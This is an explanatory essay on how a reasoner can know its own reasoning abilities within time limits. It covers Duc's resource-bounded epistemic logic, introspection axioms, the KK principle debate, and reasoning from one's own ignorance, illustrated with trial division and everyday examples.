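# How a reasoner can know its own reasoning abilities, and when that self-knowledge can be trusted

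## What does it mean for a reasoner to know its own abilities?

A reasoner is anything that draws conclusions from information it already has, such as a person, a theorem-proving program, or a software agent that plans deliveries. It can also draw conclusions about itself, including whether it already has the answer to a question and, if not, whether it could work the answer out before a deadline. A chess player with two minutes on the clock faces both questions when she decides whether to analyse a sacrifice or play a safe move, as does a student choosing which exam problem to attempt first. Knowing one's own reasoning abilities means answering such questions correctly and early enough for the answers to be useful.

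Logicians approach the subject through epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, which grew out of the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's work in the early 1960s. Its standard systems cannot address the question about deadlines, because reasoning takes no time in them.

### Reasoners who need no time

Logicians write KA for "the reasoner knows A". The computer scientist Ho Ngoc Duc, in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, lists the usual principles for this operator:

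- Closure: K(A → B) → (KA → KB). A reasoner who knows that A implies B, and who knows A, also knows B.
- Truth: KA → A. Whatever a reasoner knows is true.
- Positive introspection: KA → KKA. A reasoner who knows A knows that it knows A.
- Negative introspection: ¬KA → K¬KA. A reasoner who does not know A knows that it does not.
- Necessitation: if A is a theorem of the logic, then so is KA.

Closure and necessitation together create a problem that logicians call logical omniscience, in which the reasoner knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows. If A → B is a theorem, necessitation gives K(A → B), and closure then gives KA → KB. A reasoner that knows A therefore also knows B, however long the proof of B from A is. *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2009) gives two examples. A logically omniscient reasoner that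 knows the rules of chess also knows whether White has a strategy that never loses, and one that knows the product of two primes also knows both primes.

The same result follows from the usual semantics, in which a reasoner counts as knowing A when A holds in every possible situation compatible with its information. Logical truths hold in every situation, and a consequence of A holds wherever A does, so the reasoner counts as knowing every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows.

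This does no harm for some purposes. Halpern, Moses and Vardi point out in *Algorithmic Knowledge* that a system's designer often ascribes knowledge to its parts from outside, without anyone supposing that the parts compute what they "know". The harm comes when someone wants to predict what a reasoner with limited time will do. Artemov and Kuznets turn this complaint about computing time into a test. A logic passes if, for every valid statement of the form "F is known", a procedure can find a proof of F in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the statement. The common modal logics of knowledge fail the test unless P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Few computer scientists believe this.

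### Explicit and implicit knowledge

A common fix is to distinguish explicit from implicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what a reasoner can use without further inference. Implicit knowledge is what it could derive from its explicit knowledge given enough time. On this view, the standard axioms describe implicit knowledge reasonably well, and the mistake was to treat them as describing what people or programs know explicitly.

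Only explicit knowledge can guide action. Duc's *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories* gives the example of a travelling salesman who wants the shortest route through all the towns of a region. He knows the route implicitly, because it follows from the distances on his map, but he cannot drive it until he has computed it. Similarly, a chess player who has to move in the next minute cannot use a winning strategy that follows from the rules if he has not worked it out.

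Explicit knowledge is hard to model in logic, though, because it seems to obey no laws. Someone may know A, know that A implies B, and never have inferred B. Many researchers responded by weakening the standard logic so that reasoners draw fewer conclusions, but Duc argues that this creates a dilemma. If the weakened logic still allows some substantial inferences, its reasoners still know everything that follows by its rules. In a system by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, for example, the reasoner misses some truths of classical logic but knows every theorem of a relevance logic, a stricter logic with fewer valid inferences. If researchers weaken the logic until this no longer happens, hardly anything follows from the fact that a reasoner knows something, and the theory describes too limited a reasoner to be worth modelling.

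Duc avoids the problem by treating inference as something the reasoner does. He replaces closure with a principle of this form: if a reasoner knows A and knows that A implies B, then it knows B *after applying modus ponens*, the rule that takes one from A and "A implies B" to B. A reasoner that never performs this step may never know B, even though it is able to reach B and its logic is not defective.

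That seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't include numbers. In such a system, we can say that a reasoner will know B after some reasoning, but not whether that will take a minute or a century, so we can't say whether it will meet a deadline.

### Knowing within n steps

*Resource-Bounded Reasoning about Knowledge* (Duc 2001), a doctoral thesis at Leipzig, develops a notion of knowledge that includes a time limit. Duc writes K^n α, adding a subscript for the reasoner where there are several, and reads it as "the reasoner knows α within n units of time". This means that, if asked about α, the reasoner can reliably derive the answer "yes" in at most n units. Time is measured in whole units, and the unit can be any convenient one, such as a second or one step of a calculation.

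Because of the words "if asked", K^n α describes an ability. The reasoner may not actually know α n units from now, since it has no reason to spend time on α if it has no use for it. Duc also uses "derive" to cover any acceptable way of finding out, including looking the answer up in a reference book or asking an expert.

Both older notions, explicit and implicit knowledge, are special cases. K^0 α, knowledge within zero units of time, is explicit knowledge. If K^n α holds for *some* finite n, however large, the reasoner knows α implicitly. Duc also mentions defining implicit knowledge as whatever follows logically from explicit knowledge. The finite-time definition is stricter, since the reasoner must be able to carry out the derivation, but it is still a weak requirement because a finite time can be longer than any lifetime.

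Not everyone draws the line for explicit knowledge at zero. Most people have never considered whether 412 is greater than 12, but it would be odd to say they don't know that it is. Soysal, in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, would count it as knowledge, because on that model a person knows whatever she can easily and correctly compute. In Duc's notation, the fact might have a small n above zero. Drawing the line at zero is more convenient for questions about deadlines, because it separates already having an answer from being able to work one out.

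K^x α implies K^y α whenever y is larger than x, since a reasoner who can derive α in ten units of time can also derive it in twenty. K^n α therefore sets an upper limit on the time needed. It doesn't guarantee that the reasoner will remember α, and a reasoner who derives it today may forget it and have to derive it again next week.

Omniscience about explicit knowledge disappears under this scheme. A reasoner that can derive α within n units, and "α implies β" within n units, may not be able to derive β within n, because it may need all n units for each premise and then more time to combine them. In *Logics of algorithmic knowledge*, a section of the thesis, Duc notes that his basic logic permits this for any n. It follows only that the reasoner can derive β in some finite time. The same logic allows a reasoner that knows nothing explicitly at present but can eventually derive every theorem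 of the logic. In a sense the reasoner is still omniscient, but only about what it can derive with no limit on time, which is less of a problem.

### Ability and luck

The word "reliably" is an important part of the definition. Duc explains it in *Why explicit knowledge is not enough*, another section of the thesis, with the example of a shooter who once hits a target a kilometre away. The hit shows that hitting the target is possible, but not that the shooter has the ability to do it, because he cannot repeat the shot and nobody could safely count on him to succeed if he tried again.

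A reasoner may have many procedures it could apply to a question. One might produce the answer almost immediately, another might take years, and a third might run forever. A reasoner that picks the quick one blindly is lucky in the same way as the shooter. Duc therefore requires that the reasoner be able to choose a suitable procedure without relying on chance, and that this procedure finish with the answer. K^n α also requires it to finish within n units.

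This makes K^n α stronger than "there is a derivation of α with at most n steps", because a short derivation may exist that the reasoner cannot find in time. This is common in mathematics, where a proof that fits on a page may have taken decades to find.

### Turning the question on oneself

The statement α can also be about the reasoner's own knowledge, which is how the theory covers self-knowledge. The starting point is the two introspection principles in the standard list. Positive introspection holds when a reasoner who knows something also knows, or can come to know, that it knows it. Negative introspection holds when a reasoner who does not know something knows, or can come to know, that it does not. The phrase "can come to know" is needed when reasoning takes time, because examining one's own knowledge is itself reasoning and may take time too.

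A claim about self-knowledge therefore needs two time limits, one for the task and one for finding out about the task. K^m K^n α puts them together: within m units, the reasoner can establish that it is able to derive α within n units. (Duc's earlier system lacked the means for this. It had no well-formed sentence even for "reasoner 1 knows that reasoner 2 will know α after some reasoning".)

Whether this self-knowledge is useful in practice depends on how m compares with n. If a problem needs 500 units, a reasoner might spend them, obtain the proof, and then notice that it has one, which takes one more unit under Duc's axiom for positive introspection. It would then know that it was able to solve the problem, but too late to help it decide whether to start. Alternatively, it might see within three units that 500 would be enough. This is an advance estimate, a judgement made before doing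 the work about whether one can finish it within a time bound, and it is what the chess player and the exam student need.

Deriving a particular answer is different from settling a question. K^n α concerns the answer "yes" to α, but often a reasoner only needs the answer by the deadline, whichever it is. W^n α means that the reasoner can reliably derive either α or its negation in at most n steps, which we call deciding α within n steps. If a reasoner can derive α within n steps, or can derive its negation within n steps, then it can decide α within n steps.

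### The example of 8,633

Suppose a reasoner must decide whether 8,633 is prime, and it has memorized the primes below 100. It uses trial division, dividing the number by each of these primes in order, starting with 2, and stopping as soon as a division leaves no remainder. Each division counts as one step, and nothing else counts.

Dividing 8,633 by each of the first 23 primes, from 2 to 83, leaves a remainder. The 24th prime, 89, divides it exactly, because 8,633 = 89 × 97. After 24 divisions, the reasoner knows that the number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself.

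The reasoner can also work out the most divisions it will need to test whether any number below 10,000 is prime. A composite number in this range has at least one prime factor below 100, because two factors of 100 or more would multiply to at least 10,000. There are 25 primes below 100, so the reasoner needs at most 25 divisions.

Let α be the statement "8,633 is composite". Before the first division, the reasoner can ask itself three things:

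| Question | Notation | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Do I know α now? | K^0 α | Do I already have it that 8,633 is composite, with no dividing? |
| Can I derive α within n steps? | K^n α | Can I show within 25 divisions that 8,633 is composite? |
| Can I decide whether α within n steps? | W^n α | Can I find out within 25 divisions whether 8,633 is composite or prime? |

Someone who already knows the factors can tell which of these claims are true. K^0 α is false. For a reasoner that works up the list in order, K^23 α is false and K^24 α is true. K^25 α is then true too, because anything the reasoner can do with a shorter allowance it can also do with a longer one. W^25 α is also true, and the corresponding claim would be true of any other number below 10,000.

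A reasoner who tried 89 first, on a whim, would be like the shooter. It would finish after one division, but K^1 α would still be false of it, because it had no way of telling beforehand that 89 was the prime to try. Repeating the attempt on 8,633 would succeed every time, since division, unlike shooting, always gives the same result. Reliability in calculation must therefore mean that the procedure works across the range of numbers the reasoner might have received, not just on one number repeatedly. Trying the primes in order from 2 succeeds on all of them within 25 divisions, but starting with 89 doesn't help with most of them.

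## Why is it cheap to notice what one already knows?

The reasoner that tests 8,633 by trial division derives after 24 divisions that the number is composite. It can then notice that it knows this just by looking at the result, without repeating the divisions or constructing a proof about its own proof.

Duc turns this observation into an axiom of positive introspection. For every number x and every statement α:

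K^x α → K^(x+1) K^x α

Under the axiom of positive introspection, if a reasoner can derive α within x units of time, then within x + 1 units it can establish that it has this ability. Duc calls positive introspection "relatively easy" and justifies the axiom in one sentence, arguing that once the reasoner has proved α, it can examine its own knowledge and discover that it knows α.

### The argument step by step

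Written out in full, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. Suppose K^x α is true.
2. Someone asks the reasoner not about α but about its own ability: can it derive α within x units?
3. The reasoner can find out by trying. It starts the derivation and counts the units as they pass.
4. Since K^x α is true, the derivation ends with "yes" by unit x at the latest.
5. The reasoner now has an answer and a count. It spends one more unit reading them, and can then answer "yes" to the question about its ability.

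For the reasoner with 8,633, x is 24, so K^25 K^24 α holds. The reasoner uses 24 of those 25 units for arithmetic and one for introspection.

The case that matters most for this section is x = 0, where the axiom becomes K^0 α → K^1 K^0 α. Here the reasoner already has α and needs no derivation, so finding out that it knows α takes only one unit of effort. When x is large, the last step is still easy, but the reasoner also has to do all the work before it.

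One of step 5's two assumptions about the reasoner is that it has something to inspect. A pocket calculator keeps no record of having computed a product and cannot represent the statement "I know this product". A designer who wants a program to introspect has to give it a record of its results, a clock, and a way to express statements about itself. Duc's basic logic of algorithmic knowledge doesn't include the axiom, which he offers as an addition that "we may adopt". Without it, the logic allows reasoners who can derive α but can never find out that they can.

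The other assumption concerns luck. The reasoner that tried 89 first, on a whim, has a record of a correct answer after one division, but K^1 α is false of it. It can tell from its record only that it has the answer *now*. To conclude anything about its ability, it must also know how its method performs on other numbers. A reasoner knows this if it works through the primes in order and understands why 25 divisions are always enough. The step from having an answer to knowing that one has it is therefore safer than the full axiom, which also requires the reasoner to know how dependable its method is.

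### What "constant" means

The extra step takes the same effort whether the derivation took three units or three million, so the effort of noticing doesn't grow with the difficulty of the derivation. It can still grow with other things, but the axiom leaves out this variation by assigning one unit to every statement.

How long it takes a reasoner to notice that it knows α depends partly on α's length, because it has to read α to check whether it matches a sentence in memory, and longer sentences take longer to read. But length is a poor guide to how hard a sentence is to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, whereas anyone can verify a page of simple additions in a few minutes. Someone who has learned that Fermat's theorem is true can notice that she knows it as quickly as she would for a trivial fact of the same length.

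The cost also depends on how the reasoner searches its memory. An answer that it has just derived is already in front of it, but it has to look for one that it learned long ago. Suppose that it stores its knowledge as a collection of separate sentences. Computer scientists have several standard ways of arranging such a collection, and they differ greatly in the number of stored sentences that the reasoner must compare with α:

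| Arrangement | Method of search | Comparisons with 1,000 sentences | Comparisons with 1,000,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted list | Scan from the beginning | Up to 1,000 | Up to 1,000,000 |
| Sorted list | Look in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain α, and repeat | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
| Hash table | Calculate a position from the symbols in α and look there | Usually one or two | Usually one or two |

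A hash table can be slow if the calculation happens to send many sentences to the same position, since the reasoner must then scan all of them. A good calculation rarely does this, and the time it takes to notice that α is already known then depends almost entirely on the length of α. With an unsorted list, noticing takes longer the more the reasoner knows. In all of these arrangements, the time doesn't depend on how hard the sentence was to derive originally.

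For a particular reasoner, we can choose a unit of time long enough to cover one search, and the axiom then holds as Duc wrote it. If the reasoner keeps an unsorted list and the list becomes a thousand times longer, we need a unit about a thousand times longer too. Search time also affects what counts as explicit knowledge. If the reasoner takes a noticeable time to find α in its memory, then strictly it has K^n α for some small n above zero, and the search is part of deriving α rather than introspecting on it.

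A search of this kind finds a sentence only in the form in which it was stored. A reasoner that has stored "8,633 = 89 × 97" will not find "8,633 is composite" by looking for that sentence, though it could infer it in one short step. A fixed format can handle some variations, for example by always putting the smaller factor first, but no known format handles all of them quickly. A reasoner that could quickly recognise every logically equivalent version of a sentence could also quickly recognise every tautology of propositional logic, because all tautologies are equivalent to "A or not A". Nobody has found a method that does this quickly in every case. So even a reasoner that can quickly find any stored sentence may have to work hard to notice that it has the same information in another form.

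### Knowing that one knows that one knows

A reasoner can apply the axiom again to its own conclusion. The first application gives K^1 K^0 α from K^0 α. The reasoner can now derive K^0 α within one unit, so a second application gives K^2 K^1 K^0 α, and a third gives K^3 K^2 K^1 K^0 α. Each further "knows that it knows" adds one unit, so if the first derivation takes x units, m levels of self-knowledge take x + m units.

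In the standard logic from the previous section, noticing what one already knows takes no time. KA implies KKA, which implies KKKA, and so on without end, so a reasoner that knows one fact also knows infinitely many facts about its knowledge of it. Under Duc's axiom, a reasoner can reach any particular level, but it never has time to reach all of them.

The sentences also get longer, because each level adds another operator at the front. If the time a reasoner takes to inspect a sentence is proportional to the sentence's length, later levels take somewhat longer than earlier ones. Suppose that α has 20 symbols, each level adds three, and reading a symbol takes one tick. Inspecting α takes 20 ticks, inspecting the next sentence takes 23, and ten levels take 335 ticks, compared with 200 if the length had stayed the same. The total is still small, and it doesn't depend on the difficulty of α.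 In practice, reasoners rarely need more than a level or two. A chess player gains something by noticing that she already knows the right reply to an opening, but very little by establishing that she knows that she knows that she knows it.

### The answer must stay in place

To learn by introspection that it knows something, a reasoner must still know it when it finishes introspecting. Duc discusses this problem in *Axioms for dynamic-epistemic logic*, a section of his 2001 thesis about a system that represents steps of thought without measuring how long they take. He treats introspection as one of the reasoner's basic actions, along with applying rules of inference. He points out that a reasoner that knows α and then introspects may only know that it *previously* knew α. To conclude that it still knows α, it must also assume that its knowledge of α survived the reasoning. Duc therefore restricts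 the introspection axiom in this system to what he calls persistent statements, which a reasoner continues to know however it reasons afterwards.

A statement can fail to be persistent because the reasoner forgets it. Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 in her head must remember 1,410 (47 times 30) while she works out the rest. If she pauses to check whether she still remembers it, she may forget it. A statement can also stop being true. For example, a reasoner may know the statement "I have never examined my own knowledge", which becomes false as soon as the reasoner introspects. The reasoner can then know that it used to know the statement, but not that it knows it now, since nobody can know something false.

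Duc proposes the timed axiom for any formula, without that restriction. The two treatments are compatible if K^x α describes what the reasoner could do when someone asked. One time unit after deriving α, the reasoner can correctly report what it could do at that moment, even if it has since lost the answer. But for a decision it has to make now, the report is useful only if the reasoner still has the answer or the means to derive it again.

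This restriction is mild for a program that proves theorems and never erases them, because mathematical truths don't change. It matters more for a person doing mental arithmetic, or for a delivery agent that knows which roads are clear. Duc rejects the corresponding axiom for negative introspection for a similar reason, since a step of thought can supply the knowledge the reasoner lacked.

### When the reasoner computes instead of looking up

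So far, we have assumed that a reasoner stores what it knows, like sentences on a list. Some theories of knowledge don't make this assumption.

In the framework of Halpern, Moses and Vardi, a reasoner has some local data and an algorithm at each moment. Given a statement, the algorithm always stops and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", where "?" means it could not decide. The reasoner knows the statement if the algorithm returns "Yes". The definition sets no limit on how long the algorithm may take.

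Suppose one reasoner has a table with the factors of every number below 10,000, and another has only the list of primes below 100 and the method of trial division. In this framework, both know that 8,633 is composite, since both have algorithms that return "Yes". If asked whether it knows this, the first reasoner can look up the entry in its table. The second has no entry to look up, so it can check whether it knows only by working out the answer, which takes 24 divisions.

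The one-step axiom still holds despite this objection, because once the second reasoner has finished dividing, it needs only one more step to notice the result. But if knowing something means being able to compute it, introspection as a whole is no longer quick. A reasoner may take as long to establish that it knows something as it would to solve a hard problem, and the question "do I know this?" becomes hard to distinguish from "can I work this out?"

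Duc would not describe the second reasoner as having explicit knowledge. He similarly classifies beliefs as implicit in the deduction model of the computer scientist Kurt Konolige, where a reasoner believes whatever it can derive from a base of sentences by its own rules, because the reasoner still has to infer these beliefs before it can use them. This classification keeps true the claim that noticing explicit knowledge takes little effort, but partly by definition, since only answers the reasoner can get at immediately count as explicit. How much of a reasoner's useful knowledge is explicit in this sense remains an open question.

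Noticing what one already knows may take people more effort than it seems to. If you ask someone how many windows her home has, she probably won't have the number ready. She may imagine walking through the rooms and count as she goes. Most of us would say she knew the answer all along, but there may have been no stored number for her to notice before she counted. If she says "yes, I know that" before counting, she is predicting that her count will succeed, even though she sounds as if she is reporting what is in her memory.

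Soysal takes a position between these two views. Her model limits knowledge to what a person can compute easily, which limits how long checking can take. If "easy" means at most five seconds, someone who knows a statement can discover that she knows it in little more than five seconds, by doing the computation and noticing that it worked. This takes longer than a lookup but far less time than solving a hard problem.

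But the time limit has to be set somewhere, and different purposes call for different limits. A bookkeeper might confirm almost at once that 412 × 12 is 4,944, while someone else might need half a minute and a pencil. Whether the second person knows it depends on how much time we allow, and if she needs close to that long, she may have to do the multiplication to find out whether she knows it. On such a model, introspection takes little time because the limit is low, but it sometimes takes longer than finding a sentence in a hash table.

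Stored knowledge gives the clearest advantage when decisions have a deadline. The reasoner with the table of factors can find out that it has the answer and use the rest of its time for something else. The reasoner without the table can't learn by introspection that it has the answer until it has done the divisions.

### Knowing without being able to tell

A harder objection is that someone might know α but be unable to discover that she knows it, however much time she has. The axiom would then be false, as well as understating the effort needed to notice what one knows.

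Philosophers call the untimed principle of positive introspection, KA → KKA, the KK principle. They debated whether to accept it in the early literature on epistemic logic, which focused on a single reasoner's knowledge or belief (Ding, Holliday and Zhang, 2019, *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?*). Hintikka accepted it for a demanding sense of "know". Duc's axiom is a version of the principle with a time limit.

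Some apparent counterexamples disappear once we add the time limit. Suppose someone cannot answer a question at noon, but the answer comes to her a minute later without any help. She seems to have known it at noon without knowing that she knew. In Duc's notation, she lacked K^0 α at noon but, if her recall was reliable, she had K^60 α, counting in seconds. The axiom then implies only that she could notice this by the sixty-first second, which is consistent with her not knowing at noon that she knew.

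The philosopher Colin Radford described a more troublesome case in *Knowledge — by Examples* (1966). Jean, a French Canadian, believes that he knows no English history. A friend quizzes him anyway, and Jean gets several answers right, including dates from the lives of English monarchs, though he thinks he is guessing. He had once learned some of these dates and forgotten that he had. Radford concludes that Jean knew the answers without being sure of them, and even without believing them. Philosophers have often discussed a simpler version, in which a nervous student writes the right date in an exam but feels certain that she made it up.

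If Jean knows the date, he seems to have K^0 α, since he gives the right answer as soon as his friend asks. But he can't tell by introspection that he knows it, because nothing about the date he finds in his mind distinguishes it from a guess. More time to introspect would not obviously help.

One reply is that Jean doesn't know the date. He has the right answer but no confidence in it, and many philosophers hold that a person can't know something without believing it. Duc's requirement that the reasoner *choose* its procedure, without relying on chance, supports a related reply. Jean's procedure is to say the first date that occurs to him. That may work well for dates he once learned, but he doesn't know that it does, so he has no reason to prefer it to looking the date up. If choosing a procedure requires such a reason, Jean lacks K^0 α and the axiom doesn't apply to him, but if it's enough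 that the procedure he happens to use is dependable, he has K^0 α and is a counterexample.

The strict reading fits the theory's practical purpose better. If Jean had to decide whether to spend five minutes finding a reference book, he would go and find it, just as he would if he had never learned the dates, so having the answer in his memory doesn't save him any time. The drawback of the strict reading is that it builds some self-knowledge into the definition of K^0 α. The more a reasoner must understand about its own procedures to count as knowing α, the less remarkable it is that it can discover that it knows α.

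### Williamson's margin for error

Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) argues against the KK principle without relying on hesitation or forgetting. In his example, the short-sighted Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. Magoo can see roughly how tall it is but can't judge its height to the nearest inch, and he has thought carefully about the limits of his eyesight.

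The argument has four premises:

1. **Limited eyesight.** For every whole number i, Magoo knows this: if the tree is i + 1 inches tall, then he does not know that it isn't i inches tall.
2. **Closure.** Magoo knows whatever follows logically from what he knows, at least about the height of the tree.
3. **KK.** If Magoo knows something about the height of the tree, he knows that he knows it.
4. **Starting point.** Magoo knows that the tree isn't 0 inches tall.

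The starting point and KK imply that Magoo knows that he knows that the tree isn't 0 inches tall. By the premise about eyesight, he also knows that if the tree were 1 inch tall, he would *not* know that it isn't 0 inches tall. Together these imply that the tree isn't 1 inch tall, so by closure he knows that too. He can repeat the reasoning to establish that the tree isn't 2 inches tall, then that it isn't 3. After 666 rounds, he knows that the tree isn't 666 inches tall, which is impossible because it *is* 666 inches tall and nobody can know something false.

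At least one premise must therefore be false. Williamson rejects KK. He defends the premise about eyesight by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error. To know something, one must be right and also avoid error in cases too similar to tell apart from one's own. If the tree is i + 1 inches tall, it could easily have been i inches tall and looked much the same, so someone who ruled out i inches would be right by luck.

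Closure in Williamson's form is unrealistic because reasoning takes time, but the argument still works with Duc's weaker version, which allows some finite time for each inference. If Magoo spends one unit of time on each introspection and one on each inference, he can rule out 1 inch within two units, 2 inches within four, and 666 inches within 1,332, which is not long for a computer. Adding time limits to the premise about eyesight doesn't block the argument either, because no amount of thinking will sharpen his view of the tree. The argument is therefore a problem for Duc's axiom as well as the traditional principle, at least for knowledge that comes from inexact observation.

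It doesn't follow that introspection always fails. Suppose that Magoo's margin is 20 inches, so that he knows the tree is not a given height only if the real height is more than 20 inches away. He can then know that the tree isn't 640 inches tall, which is 26 inches off. But he can't know that he knows this, because he would also have to know it if the tree were 20 inches shorter, and a tree of 646 inches would be only six inches away from 640. For a height of 600 inches, which is 66 inches off, he can know that he knows, and he can even add a third level. In this model, each level of self-knowledge uses up another 20 inches of accuracy, much as each level uses up another unit of time under Duc's axiom, except that Magoo can't gain accuracy by waiting.

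The argument is also much weaker where there are no near misses. Trial division either leaves a remainder or it doesn't, and when a reasoner has found that 8,633 = 89 × 97, its situation does not closely resemble one in which 8,633 is prime. The reasoner can still make slips, so its reliability remains in question, but its method isn't imprecise in the way Magoo's eyesight is. Duc's axiom is therefore better supported for proof and calculation than for estimates by eye.

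### Replies from Stalnaker and Greco

Robert Stalnaker defends the KK principle, in an idealised setting, by comparing a knower to a measuring instrument. In *Luminosity and the KK Thesis* (2015), he starts from the idea that an instrument carries the information that P if, under normal conditions, it would be in its present state only if P were true. A thermometer that reads 20 and is accurate to within two degrees carries the information that the temperature is between 18 and 22. That range already includes the margin for error, so no further margin is necessary.

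This blocks the argument about Magoo at a particular step. Suppose that the tree looks to him about 660 inches tall and that, under normal conditions, his impressions are never off by more than 20 inches. He then knows that the height is between 640 and 680 inches. If the tree were exactly 640 inches tall and gave him the same impression, he would still know that it isn't 639 inches tall, since under normal conditions a 639-inch tree would never look to him like 660. The premise about limited eyesight is therefore false when i is 639. Magoo can use the argument to rule out only heights up to 639 inches, which he could already rule out from his impression.

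The same model supports KK. What Magoo knows depends on his impression and on how his eyesight works under normal conditions, so he has the same knowledge in every normal situation where he has this impression. His impression therefore carries the information that he has that knowledge, as well as the information about the tree.

A defender of Williamson can object that Magoo's supposed knowledge in the case at the edge looks more like luck. If the tree is 640 inches tall, Magoo supposedly knows that it isn't 639, yet the slightest disturbance to his eyesight might have given him the same impression of a 639-inch tree. Opponents can reply that such a disturbance would make conditions abnormal, and that knowledge depends only on what happens in normal conditions. So the two sides disagree about how much protection against error knowledge requires, and introspection offers no independent way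 to settle that.

Stalnaker's model also holds the instrument's accuracy fixed. If Magoo is unsure whether his impressions are accurate to within 20 inches or only to within 40, he may know that the tree is at least 640 inches tall without being able to tell that he knows it. The same difficulty arose with the lucky division by 89. A reasoner can notice its result, but it needs further information about its method to tell whether that result amounts to knowledge.

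Daniel Greco gives a similar defence in *Could KK Be OK?* (2014). On the kind of account he explores, someone knows that α if conditions are normal and she is in a state that, under normal conditions, she would be in only if α were true. Given a fixed standard of what is normal, anyone who meets this description is also in a state that she would normally be in only if she met it, so she knows that she knows. Greco aims to show that this is a natural way of thinking about knowledge and that the KK principle is a live option. That alone will not persuade someone who already believes that knowledge needs Williamson's extra margin.

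Greco's *Iteration and Fragmentation* (2015) offers a reply that fits Jean's case better. A mind can be fragmented, so that information is available for one purpose but not another. Many people, for example, can type a password that they can't recite. Similarly, Jean can use what he learned when a friend asks him for a date, but not when he describes what he knows or decides whether to consult a book. We say that he knows the date because we are thinking of the quiz, and that he doesn't know that he knows it because we are then thinking of a different task. If we consider only one task, it may still be true that when he knows something, he knows that he knows it.

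If that is right, the KK principle survives, but only once we specify what the knowledge is available *for*. Noticing what one knows takes little effort when the part of the reasoner that makes decisions can read the same store as the part that answers questions. A programmer can build an agent this way, but might not. For example, a delivery agent might have one component that holds the travel times and another that plans the day but can't check what the first contains. Jean is in the planner's position. He could still find out that he knows the dates by writing down twenty answers and checking them against a history book, but that would take him most of an afternoon.

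## How can a reasoner tell that it does not know something?

Jean falsely believed that he knew no English history. The standard logics of knowledge assume negative introspection, which means that a reasoner who does not know something always knows that it does not know it. Reichgelt (1989), in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, reported a consensus in favour of logics of belief that include a version of this assumption.

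When reasoning takes time, "I don't know α" can mean several things. It can mean that the reasoner doesn't have α ready, which it can often discover by checking. It can mean that the reasoner can't derive α before some deadline. It can find this out by trying, but only once the deadline has passed. Or it can mean that the reasoner could never derive α, however long it worked, and no method can establish that in every case.

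### Searching memory and finding nothing

A reasoner lacks explicit knowledge of α when α isn't among its stored sentences. It can find this out by searching its memory for α and not finding it. If the memory is well organized, a failed search takes little longer than a successful one. A failed search takes longer in an unsorted list, because the reasoner may find a stored sentence early but has to read the whole list to be sure that a sentence isn't there.

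*Reasoning Situated in Time I* (Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, 1990) builds this kind of search into a system called step logic, where each round of inference takes one tick of a clock and the reasoner can refer to the clock in its reasoning. If the reasoner did not believe α at step 5, it can conclude at step 6 that "I did not believe α at step 5".

The conclusion comes one step late because recording the reasoner's ignorance at step 5 itself would change the beliefs being described. Each new sentence of the form "I don't believe this now" would become another belief. The reasoner would also have to add infinitely many such sentences, since there are always infinitely many things it doesn't believe. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis therefore let self-knowledge lag slightly behind and put a date on it. The date keeps the conclusion true even if the reasoner learns α at step 9, since it still did not believe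 α at step 5.

They also limit the rule to sentences that already occur inside something the reasoner believes. Someone who believes "if it rains, the match is off" can notice that she has no belief that it is raining, but she doesn't notice her ignorance of topics she has never thought about. Hearing a question can extend the rule's range by bringing a new sentence to her attention.

### The older brother

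People often use their own ignorance as evidence about the world. A woman who is asked whether she has an older brother may say no at once, although she has no direct evidence for it, as Reichgelt observes of his own case. She reasons that she would know about an older brother if she had one, and she knows of none. The computer scientist Robert Moore called this autoepistemic reasoning, or reasoning from one's own beliefs, and gave a formal theory of it in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic* (1985).

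Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis programmed a reasoner that draws this conclusion one step at a time. To fill in some details, suppose that a woman starts with two rules. One is "if I didn't know a moment ago that I have an older brother, then I don't have one". The other is "if my parents' first child was a boy, then I have an older brother". Under the rules of step logic, her beliefs develop as follows, depending on whether she receives some news at step 2:

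| Step | Without news | With news at step 2 that the first child was a boy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has the two rules, and no belief about a brother | Has the two rules, and no belief about a brother |
| 2 | Notices that she knew of no brother at step 1 | Notices that she knew of no brother at step 1, and hears the news |
| 3 | Concludes that she has no older brother | Concludes that she has no older brother, and also that she has one |
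| 4 | Keeps this conclusion | Notices the contradiction |
| 5 | Keeps this conclusion | Stops relying on either conclusion, but derives again from the news that she has a brother |

She doesn't conclude again at step 5 that she has no brother, because that conclusion depends on her not having known of a brother a moment earlier, and at that moment she believed she had one. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic, meaning that new information can remove conclusions as well as add them.

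### When the inference is safe

The woman's inference is valid. If she would know of any older brother she had, and she knows of none, then she has none. If her conclusion is wrong, one of those two premises must be false.

The first premise to examine is that she would know. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *KR & R*, a set of lecture slides on knowledge representation, list this as one of several grounds for a default assumption and call it familiarity. Their examples are an older brother and very unusual events. Someone who has heard nothing about an earthquake in her city this morning can conclude that there wasn't one, but hearing nothing about a lost umbrella doesn't show that nobody in the city lost one. The premise can fail even for brothers, for instance if her parents gave up a son for adoption before she was born.

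The premise is most secure when the reasoner knows that its list is complete. The reasoner from the earlier example has memorized all the primes below 100. If 91 isn't on its list, it can conclude that 91 isn't prime (91 = 7 × 13). It can't draw the same conclusion about 8,633, because that number would be missing from the list whether or not it was prime.

The premise that she knows of no brother can also be false. Her search may miss something in her memory, as Jean's did, or she may have the information in pieces that she hasn't yet put together. Suppose that at step 1 she already believed that her parents' first child was a boy, but hadn't concluded that she has a brother. Her search at step 1 finds no brother. At step 2 she works out that she has one, but at step 3 she still concludes from the search that she has none. She soon notices the conflict, but if step 2 had taken her a week,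 she would have relied on a false conclusion for a week. The inference is therefore safer for facts that people usually learn directly, such as who their siblings are, than for facts that they would have to work out.

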